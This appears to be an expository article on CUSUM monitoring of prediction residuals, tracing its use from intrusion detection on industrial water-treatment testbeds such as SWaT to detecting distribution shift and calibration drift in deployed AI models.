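# CUSUM monitoring of prediction residuals: from industrial intrusion detection to distribution shift in deployed AI models

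## Residuals, cumulative sums and distribution shift

CUSUM monitoring of prediction residuals is a statistical method for detecting changes in how a process behaves. A model predicts each new measurement, and a detector keeps a running total of the prediction errors, called the cumulative sum (CUSUM). When small errors in one direction persist, the total climbs and the detector raises an alarm. The method began in factory quality control in the 1950s. Engineers now use it to look for intruders in water plants and power grids, and statisticians have proposed it for monitoring AI models after release, where the usual concern is that conditions no longer match the data on which the developers tested the model.

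### Industrial control systems and their readings

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers and actuators that runs a physical process such as water treatment, power generation or chemical production. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic unit as a loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller uses that value and a target, called the set point, to compute a command, which it sends to an actuator such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor. The actuator changes the process, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

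An attacker inside such a system can falsify a reading on its way to the controller, or a command on its way to a valve, without changing the usual addresses and formats of the network traffic. It is harder to make the false data consistent with the physics of the process. In *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) give the example of opening an intake valve, which should raise the water level in the tank. If the level doesn't change, something is wrong with the controller, the actuator or the sensor, either because of an attack or because a part has broken.

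The same regularity makes the next reading predictable. If a tank has a floor area of two square metres, an inflow of 0.1 cubic metres a minute and a closed outlet, its level should rise by five centimetres a minute. The current level and valve commands therefore nearly determine the level a minute later. Engineers can derive a model of this behaviour from physical equations or fit one to recorded data. The simplest fitted models predict the next reading as a weighted sum of the last several readings, and more detailed ones also use the valve commands.

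Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compute the residual as the sensor measurement minus the prediction. If the water level in a tank rises by 4.6 centimetres instead of the predicted 5, the residual is −0.4 centimetres. Whether that is large depends on the plant, because pulsing pumps, sensor noise and model error produce residuals even in normal operation.

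A detector therefore needs a record of the residuals that occur during normal operation. That record, together with the mean and standard deviation estimated from it, is the baseline. Plant researchers usually collect it while the plant runs undisturbed. For example, Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017) trained their detectors on a log of normal operation from SWaT, a small but fully working water-purification plant. Subtracting the baseline mean from a residual and dividing by the baseline standard deviation puts the residuals from every sensor on the same scale, where a value of 1 is common and a value of 3 is rare.

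### The cumulative sum

The obvious test is to sound an alarm whenever a single residual passes a fixed limit, often three standard deviations. This works for large, abrupt deviations. It is poor at catching small ones that last, because each residual looks innocent alone and the test forgets it at once. The cumulative sum keeps them:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0, with an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

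Here x_t is the residual at step t in standard deviations, k is the allowance and h is the threshold. Other writers call the allowance the bias, slack, drift or reference value. Bourazas (2026), in the university lecture course *Statistical Process Control*, explains why the formula needs both the subtraction and the floor at zero. A plain sum of residuals wanders away from zero even when nothing has changed, because its variance grows with every observation. Subtracting k at each step pulls the sum downward, and only a real shift larger than k can overcome that pull for long. The floor at zero discards old evidence of normality. Without it, a quiet month would leave the sum so far below zero that a later deviation would have to bring it all the way back up before it could raise an alarm.

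A short trace shows the arithmetic. The allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 4.

| Step | Residual | Residual minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

The total passes 4 at the eighth value, which triggers the alarm. The largest residual is 1.6, so a limit of three standard deviations on individual residuals would never have triggered one. The total also gives a rough estimate of when the shift began. It was last zero at step 2, so the usual estimate is step 3.

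This version responds only to upward shifts. A two-sided chart runs a second total on the residuals with their signs reversed and raises an alarm when either total passes the threshold h. Plant detectors often accumulate the residual's absolute value instead, as Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues do in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. The absolute value averages above zero even in normal operation, so the allowance must exceed that average. Otherwise, Murguia and Ruths point out, the total keeps climbing and false alarms are inevitable, however high h is.

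E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published the CUSUM method in 1954 in "Continuous Inspection Schemes". Factories already had control charts, which Walter Shewhart had invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s, but those judged each sample separately. Abraham Wald had since developed a sequential test that accumulates evidence for one hypothesis against another and stops when the evidence suffices. Page observed that his scheme amounts to running Wald's test repeatedly, which suits an inspector who must keep watching a production line after a test shows no change.

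Two averages describe how well such a detector performs. The false-alarm interval is the average number of observations until an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Statisticians call both average run lengths, and write ARL0 for the false-alarm interval. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

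For the settings in the trace, an approximation that Bourazas takes from the statistician David Siegmund gives about 340 observations between false alarms and a delay of about eight observations in detecting a rise of one standard deviation in the mean. An upper limit at three standard deviations gives fewer false alarms, about one in 740 observations if the residuals are normally distributed, but takes about 44 observations on average to detect the same rise.

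The detection delay in a single run can be far from the average. Bourazas works through a simulation of twenty successive samples, each with five measurements, in which the true mean rises by a fifth of a standard deviation from the eleventh sample on. No sample mean crosses the three-standard-deviation limits, but a CUSUM tuned for small shifts, with a false-alarm interval of 200 samples, alarms at the thirteenth. Siegmund's approximation gives an average delay of about 22 samples for a shift this small. The alarm came sooner here because three of the early readings after the change happened to be high. On the same data, the dating rule places the change at the eighth sample, three samples too early, because the cumulative sum was last at zero at the seventh.

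These figures assume that successive observations are independent, but raw plant readings are not, since a tank that is fuller than average now will still be fuller than average a second later. Bourazas shows that, for a chart with a nominal false-alarm interval of 200, the actual interval falls to 38 when each observation retains half of the previous one's deviation from the mean. When successive deviations are negatively correlated, the interval rises to 743 and the chart reacts slowly. The standard remedy is to predict each observation from the earlier ones and accumulate the residuals, which are close to independent noise if the model is good. A good prediction model therefore both encodes the plant's physics and makes the false-alarm figures roughly correct.

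### Distribution shift

A deployed AI model also makes predictions, and its developers have a record of its past behavior, usually its performance on a validation set, which is held-out data they used to assess the model before deployment. Distribution shift is a change, after deployment, in the inputs X that the model receives or in how those inputs relate to the correct outputs, or labels, Y. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of shift.

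In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a hospital trains a model for assessing chest pain mostly on elderly patients, and a clinic beside a university then adopts it. The clinic's patients are much younger, but a patient of a given age and with given symptoms has the same risk in both places.

In label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), does not. For example, a much larger share of patients in a waiting room have flu in January than in July, but flu causes much the same fever and cough in both months.

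In concept drift, the inputs keep their distribution but P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, when many residents leave a city, a flat of the same size on the same street sells for less than it would have the year before.

The three kinds of shift affect the residuals differently. The house-price model will overestimate one sale after another, and a cumulative sum is best at detecting such runs of errors with the same sign. The chest-pain model may predict as well as before if it learned enough from the few young patients in its training data, or it may fail badly. Knowing that the inputs changed is not enough to tell which. A flu model that has learned the summer infection rate will tend to underestimate in winter. Real changes tend to combine these shifts, as when a hospital buys new scanners and revises its treatment guidelines in the same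 year.

With large language models, the system itself can also change. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) lists model updates, new retrieval sources, altered tools and revised refusal policies among the causes of drift, along with changes in what users ask. Xie treats monitoring such systems as the problem Page worked on, which is to choose a score, estimate how it behaves under reference conditions, and raise an alarm as quickly as possible when it persistently departs from that behavior, while limiting false alarms.

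Residuals are harder to obtain for medical predictions than for plant sensors. A plant's next sensor reading completes the residual within minutes at most, but the correct answer to a medical prediction may arrive months later or never. Dolin and colleagues count the scarcity of such labels among the main obstacles to monitoring clinical AI. They also cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

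The other difficulty is the baseline, where plants and AI models have more in common. A plant detector takes its baseline from recorded normal operation. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids (2025)*, for example, describes a CUSUM detector whose designers set the allowance and threshold from historical residuals. A model monitor often takes its baseline from a validation set. Either baseline may stop matching later data, and an operator cannot tell from the CUSUM statistic alone whether the process has changed or the baseline was wrong.

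An error in the baseline can greatly change how often a CUSUM chart raises false alarms. Bourazas computes how soon an upward chart with an allowance of 0.5 and an average of 200 observations between false alarms will signal under various shifts in the data. The same numbers hold if the process never moved and the baseline was off by the same amount. If the true mean is a quarter of a standard deviation above the baseline mean, the average time to an alarm falls from 200 observations to about 56. If it is a quarter below, the time rises to about 970, and the chart will also be slow to detect a real upward change. An error in the spread does more damage. When the data vary twice as much as the baseline implies, alarms come about every 15 observations even if the mean is exactly right.

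A plant's log comes from the plant being monitored, but a model's validation set may come from another hospital, another year or another population of users. The baseline is then wrong from the first day of deployment, before any drift. Xie notes that a fixed baseline may also be inadequate, however carefully it was chosen, when the monitored systems themselves learn and adapt. Whether the plant design transfers to AI models depends largely on how often the baseline fails in these ways, and on whether the people who receive an alarm can find out that it has failed.

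## How the detectors work in industrial plants, and what they caught

### The SWaT testbed

Researchers most often test these detectors on data from SWaT, the water-purification plant mentioned above. SWaT, short for Secure Water Treatment, is a testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that purifies about 19 litres of water a minute. *Challenges in Machine Learning based approaches for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (Ahmed, Raman and Mathur) describes its six stages. Stage 1 takes in raw water and stores it in a tank. Stage 2 doses the water with chemicals, stage 3 passes it through fine membranes, and stage 4 removes free chlorine. Stage 5 purifies the water by reverse osmosis, and stage 6 stores the purified water, some of which goes back to wash the membranes in stage 3. The plant has 25 sensors, which measure levels, flows, pressures and chemical properties such as acidity,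 and 26 actuators, mostly pumps and valves.

*Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2018) describes a dataset that covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks, with every sensor and actuator logged once a second. The files divide the eleven days more evenly, into 138 hours of normal operation and 125 hours that contain the attacks. There are 36 attacks with a possible physical effect, and all but one lasted less than half an hour. The attackers falsified sensor readings, sent false commands, or did both. In one attack, they held the reported level of the first tank at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes while the inlet valve was open, to try to make the tank overflow.

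### From a normal record to an alarm

Designers start from a record of normal operation and usually leave attacks out of it on purpose, because a detector trained on known attacks can miss new kinds. In *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems*, Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021) trained a classifier on examples of attacks. It recognised more than 99.93% of known attacks on SWaT without a false alarm, but it missed kinds of attack that were not in its training data. Even a normal record needs some cleaning. Kravchik and Shabtai dropped the first 16,000 seconds, almost four and a half hours, because the plant was still warming up.

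The designers then need a model that predicts each reading. For a water tank, physics supplies one. Urbina and colleagues compute the level one second ahead as

next level = current level + (inflow − outflow) / floor area of the tank.

This is a simple case of a linear state-space model, which has the general form

x_(t+1) = A x_t + B u_t and y_t = C x_t,

plus noise. Here x_t is the state of the process, u_t stands for the inputs, such as flows or valve commands, and y_t for the sensor readings. A, B and C are matrices of constants. In the tank, the state and the reading are both the water level, so A and C equal 1, and B converts flows into changes of level. In other processes the sensors show the state only partly, or with a lot of noise. The standard tool for that case is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the state. After each reading it moves the estimate part of the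 way towards what the sensors report, and it moves further when the sensors are precise compared with the model.

Few processes are as simple as a tank. According to Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, a group of experts from Singapore's water agency spent months on a model of SWaT and failed to produce one. Wolsing and colleagues presented their own detector, GeCo, at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It finds the equations by search. For each reading, GeCo fits many candidate equations that use up to three other readings, and keeps the one with the smallest squared error on the normal record. For the first tank, a search limited to two inputs produced

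level = previous level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009.

Conservation of mass requires the two factors to be equal, since a litre that enters raises the level as much as a litre that leaves lowers it. The search included no such rule, yet the fitted factors differ by less than 3%. An engineer can check an equation like this against the plant's drawings.

Neural networks can learn more complicated relations, though an engineer cannot check them in the same way. A recurrent network reads past values one step at a time and keeps a running summary of them. In *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks*, Kim, Yun and Kim (2019) used recurrent networks to predict the last second of a 100-second window from the seconds before it. A convolutional network slides short filters along the recent values of each reading. Kravchik and Shabtai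 found that their convolutional networks trained 15 to 40 times faster than a recurrent one and detected attacks better. Both groups got better results from a separate model for each stage than from one model of the whole plant.

A model that takes the pump states as given can miss an attack that switches on a pump. If the pump runs, the water level falls as the model predicts, and the residual stays small. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, note that many attacks alter the control program in this way and leave the process dynamics intact. Kim et al. and Wolsing et al. predict actuator states as well as sensor readings. This can catch some of these attacks, because in normal operation the controller runs a pump only under certain conditions, and a pump that runs at the wrong time produces a residual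 in its predicted state.

GeCo keeps a separate cumulative sum of absolute residuals for every sensor and actuator, with an allowance and a threshold taken from the record of normal operation. It raises an alarm when any sum passes its threshold. Urbina and colleagues reset the sum to zero after an alarm, while GeCo keeps the alarm on until the sum falls back below the threshold. GeCo also caps the sum so that the alarm can clear soon after a long attack ends.

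Separate sums also help an operator find the component under attack. Wolsing and colleagues drew a map in which two readings are one step apart if one appears in the other's equation. Across four datasets, GeCo's alarms were on average half a step from the attacked component. The researchers then showed the alarms from three attacks and one false alarm to six practitioners, most from industrial firms. The practitioners misread one of the 18 attack cases. Three of the six recognised the false alarm, and two more said they could find no attack in it.

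### Why accumulation helps

Urbina and colleagues surveyed earlier detectors in 2016 and found that the great majority judged each residual alone. They compared that approach with a cumulative sum on the second stage of SWaT, where a pump doses the water with acid to control its pH. In normal operation, the controller switches the pump on when the pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. The pH responds only after a delay, so it swings well past both limits, and the prediction model has to include the delay. The researchers set both tests to a false-alarm probability of 0.01 and then attacked the plant.

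In one attack, the controller received a false, high pH reading, so the pump kept running. Both tests raised an alarm. In another attack, the pump kept running after commands to switch off but reported that it was off, and only the cumulative sum raised an alarm. A model that relies on the pump's reported state predicts that the pH will recover, but the acid keeps lowering it, so the errors persist.

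The two tests had the same false-alarm probability, so the cumulative sum did not do better simply by raising alarms more readily. Still, this was a single attack, and Urbina and colleagues warn that it is very easy to devise attacks that a detector will catch. Wolsing and colleagues give a similar example from the first stage, where an attacker forced a pump to stay off. The individual residuals did not clearly reveal the attack, but the cumulative sum passed its threshold.

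In live tests on SWaT, Raman and colleagues combined a forecasting model with four statistics of the residuals. CUSUM had the shortest delay, detecting attacks less than nine seconds after their launch. This does not show that CUSUM is faster than a limit on single readings, because two of the other statistics, entropy and skewness, also need a run of residuals before they can be computed. CUSUM, which waits for evidence to build up, is usually no faster than such a limit at detecting a large, abrupt deviation.

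Unlike ordinary distribution shift, an attacker who knows how the detector works can deliberately keep deviations too small to raise an alarm. Adding up deviations over time reduces the harm that even this attacker can do. In an experiment on a water tank, Urbina and colleagues found that a CUSUM detector with about one false alarm every 170 minutes could keep undetected attacks from spilling water. A test on single readings could do this only with many false alarms.

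### What the detectors caught

Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of the full design on SWaT in *Anomaly Detection in Cyber Physical Systems Using Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained a recurrent network on normal data from one of the six stages, then ran a two-sided CUSUM for each sensor, with limits chosen by experiment. Kravchik and Shabtai report that the method detected nine of ten attacks, with four false positives. Goh and colleagues point out that it also identifies which sensor is under attack. Ten attacks are a small sample. If they were independent draws from a larger set, nine detections would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 55% to nearly 100%.

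In 2020 Raman and other researchers at the same university tried a simpler predictor, a multilayer perceptron, which is a neural network without the memory of a recurrent one. It predicted each flow and level sensor's readings from that sensor's past readings, and CUSUM tested the residuals. Raman and colleagues report that the detector found about 99.91% of the anomalies and raised no false alarms. Such a precise percentage presumably counts seconds of data rather than attacks, so it is not comparable with nine out of ten attacks. The detector also covered only readings that vary continuously, and a model that uses one sensor at a time can miss an attack that shows up only in the relation between sensors. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues used such relations in a water treatment system. Their mathematical model connects two stages of the system, which allowed a CUSUM detector to find attacks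 downstream of where they began.

Predicting the next reading appears to account for much of the low false-alarm rate. Raman and colleagues also report results for four standard methods that learn what normal readings look like without predicting the next one. Between 35% and 64% of the alarms from those methods were false.

Kravchik and Shabtai also got good results from residuals, but without CUSUM. In the published version of their 2018 paper, they detected 31 of the 36 attacks with three false positives. (The preprint counted 32 detected attacks.) Their detector takes the largest standardised residual among all the readings and raises an alarm if it stays above a limit for a set time, which they chose from a range of 50 to 300 seconds. They had also tried CUSUM, but their own rule worked better and needed only two settings, while CUSUM needed two for every sensor and actuator. Like CUSUM,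 their rule requires a deviation to last, so the result does not favour judging readings one at a time. However, a single small residual restarts the clock under their rule, while it would only slightly lower a cumulative sum.

Kim and colleagues detected 29 of the 36 attacks. They decided against CUSUM partly because the prediction errors for one chemical sensor in stage 2 grew during the test period and never came back down, which would make a cumulative sum keep climbing. Their detector instead compares the errors in one stretch of time with those in neighbouring stretches, and raises an alarm when the large ones are more than six times the small ones. It therefore tolerates errors that have settled at a higher level, but reacts slowly to errors that build up gradually. In the last attack in the dataset, the score stayed low while the errors grew, and rose only when the errors dropped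 sharply at the end.

Some of the attacks these detectors missed had done nothing to the plant. Kim and colleagues checked their misses against notes from the testbed's staff. One attack opened a valve whose state is not in the dataset. Another failed because its target tank was already full, and a third failed because mechanical interlocks kept the pumps from starting. No residual detector can find an attack that leaves the readings unchanged, so detecting all 36 attacks was not a realistic target. Other misses were real failures, including an attack that set a conductivity reading, normally below 15 microsiemens per centimetre, to 16. The prediction error was too small to trigger an alarm.

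Counts from different papers are hard to compare because each group has its own rule for whether an alarm shortly after an attack counts as a detection. Wolsing and colleagues avoided this problem by running GeCo and five earlier detectors through the same software with the same scoring. They also built a detector from 33 rules that experts had written for SWaT, such as that a certain pump must be off when a certain tank is nearly empty.

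| Detector | Basis of the alarm | Attacks detected, of 36 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | Fitted equations with CUSUM | 31 | 4 |
| Invariant | Rules extracted automatically from normal data | 31 | 182 |
| SIMPLE | Four simple checks on the readings | 27 | 18 |
| Network of Kim and colleagues | Relative size of prediction errors | 27 | 36 |
| TABOR | Learned sequences and timings of plant states | 20 | 27 |
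| Expert rules | 33 rules written by hand | 19 | 3 |
| PASAD | Distance from patterns in past signals | 16 | 14 |

GeCo ties with one other detector for the most detections, but raises far fewer false alarms. The gap between GeCo and the network of Kim and colleagues should be treated with some caution, because Kim and colleagues originally reported 29 detections and 20 false alarms for their network. Reimplementing and rescoring a detector can evidently change its results considerably. Wolsing and colleagues also tuned two of GeCo's settings separately for each dataset.

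GeCo raised four false alarms in 125 hours, or about one every 31 hours. Ahmed and colleagues propose that a detector for a city-scale plant should catch at least 99% of attacks and raise less than one false alarm in six months. At the rate in the table, GeCo would raise about 140 in that time. Its 86% detection rate also falls short, although some of the missed attacks may have been undetectable.

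GeCo did better on some other datasets. It detected 11 of 14 attacks on a water-distribution testbed with no false alarms, and 45 of 50 on a power testbed with eight false alarms. On BATADAL, a simulated town water network with hourly readings, it detected all 14 attacks with no false alarms in more than 6,000 hours of data. That would meet the proposed standard, but a simulation includes problems such as ageing valves and fouled sensors only if someone programs them in. GeCo also detected all five attacks in a standard chemical-process dataset after training on five and a half hours of normal data.

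Large language models have so far been poor substitutes for these small, specialised predictors. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* (2026) describes a test of a detector based on such a model on SWaT. The detector needed more than the available 96 gigabytes of memory to run on the whole process. When researchers ran it on one subprocess at a time, it raised alerts almost constantly, with the partial exception of a subprocess whose data hardly varied.

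### The conditions behind these results

Physics keeps the readings in a plant within narrow bounds. Raman and colleagues contrast this with office computer networks, whose behaviour is far more varied and uncertain. Some plant readings are less tightly bound than others. The level in a tank follows from the flows, whatever the water's quality, but the pH also depends on where the water came from. Ahmed and colleagues' pH model fitted its training data closely, but its residuals looked quite different in the live plant, where the incoming water had a different pH.

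The reading needed to compute each residual also arrives at the next time step, one second later in SWaT. The 138 hours of normal operation therefore give nearly half a million residuals for every sensor, enough to estimate their mean and spread precisely. Fast feedback also makes prediction easier, because each prediction starts from the latest reading. The model only has to predict a small change, and its errors do not build up from one prediction to the next. This is why GeCo can model nonlinear processes with rough linear equations. The new reading may itself be false, which is what the detector tests for.

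Normal operation in a plant also repeats. A controller that repeatedly fills a tank to one level and drains it to another takes the process through the same states, so a few days of data can represent a much longer period. Urbina and colleagues recorded network traffic at a large working water facility in the United States and found that 91.5% of the signals were constant, 5.3% moved between discrete values, and 3.2% varied continuously. Wolsing and colleagues found that GeCo detected attacks almost as well with a tenth of the BATADAL training data as with all of it.

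Repetition in a plant's operation helps a detector only with behaviour that its training data contains. In the normal data from SWaT, one of the pumps that dose the water in stage 2 never changes state. When it ran during the test period, the network of Kim and colleagues raised false alarms, probably because the training data had no example of the pump running. Ahmed and colleagues note that the dataset covers only one of the plant's operating modes and lacks the normal behaviour of several backup pumps.

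## Choosing what to accumulate when the monitored system is an AI model

Detectors in industrial plants get their residuals almost at once, but a company that runs a chatbot may never find out whether a particular answer was right. The CUSUM formula can stay the same for a deployed AI model, but designers need a different input, one that they can compute soon after each prediction and that changes when the model gets worse.

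*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) divides monitoring methods by whether they use correct answers. A monitor that has the correct answers can compare the model's accuracy, or a similar measure, with its value on the validation set. Otherwise, it can only compare the model's inputs or outputs with those from an earlier period.

| Signal | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
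| Prediction error on labelled cases | The correct answer for each case | Errors in cases that nobody labels |
| Daily performance figure | Enough labelled cases every day | Faults in a small share of cases |
| Calibration error | Predicted probabilities and outcomes | Loss of the ability to tell cases apart |
| Error estimated from a few true labels and many model-made ones | A steady supply of true labels, and a labelling model | Small changes, because the estimate is noisy |
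| Distance of inputs from the baseline | Inputs only | Concept drift |
| Scores from a judge | A second model | Mistakes that the judge also makes |
| The model's own token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | Confident mistakes |
| Score on a fixed set of test questions | Answers prepared once | Changes in what users ask, and faults that the questions do not trigger |

### Errors and calibration

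When correct answers arrive for at least some cases, the simplest signal is the prediction error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a numerical prediction such as a house price, the error is the same residual as in an industrial plant. A total of errors responds to any shift that makes the model wrong more often, but not to harmless changes in the inputs. However, if outcomes take 30 days to arrive, the first evidence of a change also takes 30 days. Labelled cases are also rarely a random sample. If doctors order biopsies mainly for scans that a model marks as suspicious, most of the cancers it misses will enter the total late or never.

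Another option is to combine each day's labelled cases into one performance figure. For example, a clinic that screens mammograms could accumulate the daily shortfall from its model's usual accuracy. Averaging reduces noise, but some popular measures miss important errors. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. It depends only on how the model ranks patients. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which the ranking stayed about as good, while the predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates. If a model starts to halve every patient's predicted risk, its AUC does not change, but doctors who treat everyone above a fixed risk will treat too few people.

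Calibration error measures this kind of failure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. The residual for each case is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability. In a calibrated model these residuals average zero.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, built a CUSUM for calibration. The user first specifies a kind of miscalibration to look for, by choosing two constants in the formula

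g = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

Here p is the model's probability, and g is the probability that would be correct if the model had lost calibration in the specified way. The constant δ multiplies the odds of the event. A γ below 1 describes an overconfident model, whose probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. After each outcome, the chart adds the logarithm of the ratio of that outcome's probability under g to its probability under p, and sets the total to zero if it becomes negative.

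Suppose the chart is set to detect overconfidence, with δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and the model gives an event a probability of 0.8. Then g is 0.67. The total changes by log(0.67/0.8), or −0.18, if the event happens and by log(0.33/0.2), or +0.51, if it does not. While the model is calibrated, the event happens 80% of the time and the average change is about −0.04, so the chart needs no separate allowance. If the true rate is 67%, the average change is about +0.05 and the total drifts upward.

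In simulations with one case at a time, the chart gave a false alarm every 225 to 234 cases on average. When Franck and colleagues doubled the true odds of the event, the alarm came after 37 cases on average. Other changes of similar size took 28 to 43 cases to detect. In every simulation, the chart was set to detect exactly the change that occurred, which users usually can't count on.

They also tested the chart on a neural network that sorts small photographs into vehicles and animals. They first had to correct the network's raw scores, which were so overconfident that the total climbed from the start. For a network trained on all ten kinds of image in the dataset, the correction turns a raw score of 0.99 into a probability of about 0.66. They then trained a network without pictures of birds or planes, corrected its scores, and monitored it on 8,000 pictures of the familiar kinds followed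 by 2,000 of birds and planes. The chart raised no alarm during the first 8,000 pictures, then raised one after 47 of the new pictures.

The conditions were favourable because a correct label followed every picture at once and all the unfamiliar pictures arrived together. Franck and colleagues had also fitted the correction on the same pictures they monitored, to guarantee a calibrated start. Charts set to detect overconfidence, or more vehicles than predicted, raised an alarm, but charts set to detect the opposite changes never did. Someone who does not know how a model will fail therefore needs several charts.

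Even a full set of calibration charts doesn't show whether a model can distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, for example when a model overestimates the risk for men and underestimates it for women by the same amount. Separate totals for men and women would reveal these errors.

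### When people act on the prediction

If doctors trust a model that predicts sepsis, they treat the patients with the highest predicted risk, and many of those patients then stay well, so good predictions end up looking like false alarms. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues use the term performativity for predictions that change the outcomes they are about.

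Industrial plants have a similar loop, since the controller's response to sensor readings changes later readings. Plant detectors can handle this because their models can take the controller's commands as inputs. But many clinical models predict only what would happen under standard care, so when a patient receives extra treatment, the outcome is weak evidence of whether the prediction was right.

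A hospital can restrict monitoring to patients who received standard care, but these are mostly patients with low predicted risk, and the mix changes as doctors' trust in the model changes. The model's overall error rate on these patients can therefore change even when it predicts as well as before. Feng and colleagues instead track how often the predicted event occurs among untreated patients at each level of predicted risk. They prove that this gives valid results under either of two assumptions.

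One assumption is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat must be unrelated to how the patient would have fared without treatment. This holds if doctors base the decision only on predicted risk. If they also consider recorded facts such as age, the monitor can track patients of different ages separately.

But doctors often notice things that aren't in the records, and treat the patients who look most ill. The untreated patients are then healthier than others with the same predicted risk. Monitoring still works if this difference stays constant over time, an assumption Feng and colleagues call time-constant selection bias. Suppose 30% of all patients at some level of predicted risk would develop the condition without treatment, but only 22% of the untreated do. If the rate among the untreated rises to 28% and the gap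 is still eight points, the rate for all patients must have risen to 36%. The assumption would fail if, for instance, doctors began to rely on the model instead of their own observations, since this would change the gap.

The detector accumulates a quantity that statisticians call the score. With a logistic model, the score for one patient is

s = (y − p) z,

where y is the outcome, p is the probability expected from earlier patients, and z holds the quantities along which errors might vary, such as the predicted risk. It is a calibration residual with a weight, so errors in high-risk patients count for more. The detector adds up the scores from every possible starting point to the present and uses the largest total in either direction. It compares this total with a threshold that it recomputes as patients arrive, because the mix of untreated patients keeps changing.

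In simulations where the model deteriorated most for high-risk patients, detection was slower when doctors trusted the model more, because they treated almost all the patients whose untreated outcomes would have revealed the problem. A common alternative gives more weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat. At the highest level of trust, it never detected the change, even though it used the exact probabilities of treatment.

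Feng and colleagues then applied their detector to past records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. A model trained on data from January 2018 to May 2019 predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. The first 200 patients after training served as the baseline, and monitoring started in mid-December 2019. The detector raised an alarm in late 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers suggest three possible causes, which the detector could not distinguish: the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' general health.

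Monitoring the continually retrained model from October 2020 produced no alarm. This run is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because it began after much of the disruption had happened. Retraining raised the model's AUC from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still not far above guessing. The absence of an alarm meant that the model's predicted risks were about right on average, but it was little evidence of how useful they were.

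The detector also had a 20% chance of a false alarm over the monitoring period, and the researchers assumed conditional exchangeability but could not confirm it. A Bayesian method raised an alarm at about the same time, but it used the same data and assumption.

### Stretching a few labels

Often a team can afford to check a few cases by hand while thousands go unchecked. Another model can label the rest, but its mistakes will distort the estimated error rate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the hand-checked cases to correct the distortion. In its simplest form, their estimate is

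error rate by model-made labels on unchecked cases + (error rate by true labels − error rate by model-made labels), with the part in brackets measured on the checked cases.

For example, a labelling model might find errors in 12% of the unchecked answers and 14% of the checked ones, while people find errors in 20% of the checked ones. The estimated error rate is then 12 + (20 − 14) = 18%. This estimate is right on average however bad the labelling model is, but a good model makes it less noisy.

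Their monitor raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the average error since deployment exceeds the baseline error by more than a set tolerance. Users choose the probability that it will ever raise a false alarm, which was at most 25% in the main experiments. A CUSUM, by contrast, will eventually raise a false alarm.

The main language-model experiment used a small question-answering model. Each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled questions. From step 200 on, the model received questions it could not answer correctly. The average error since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 530.

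With the model-made labels, the alarm came about 300 steps after the change instead of about 330. The benefit depended on the labelling model. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. These figures come from a version that adjusts how much it relies on the model-made labels. With fixed reliance, the weakest model brought the alarm forward only to step 528.

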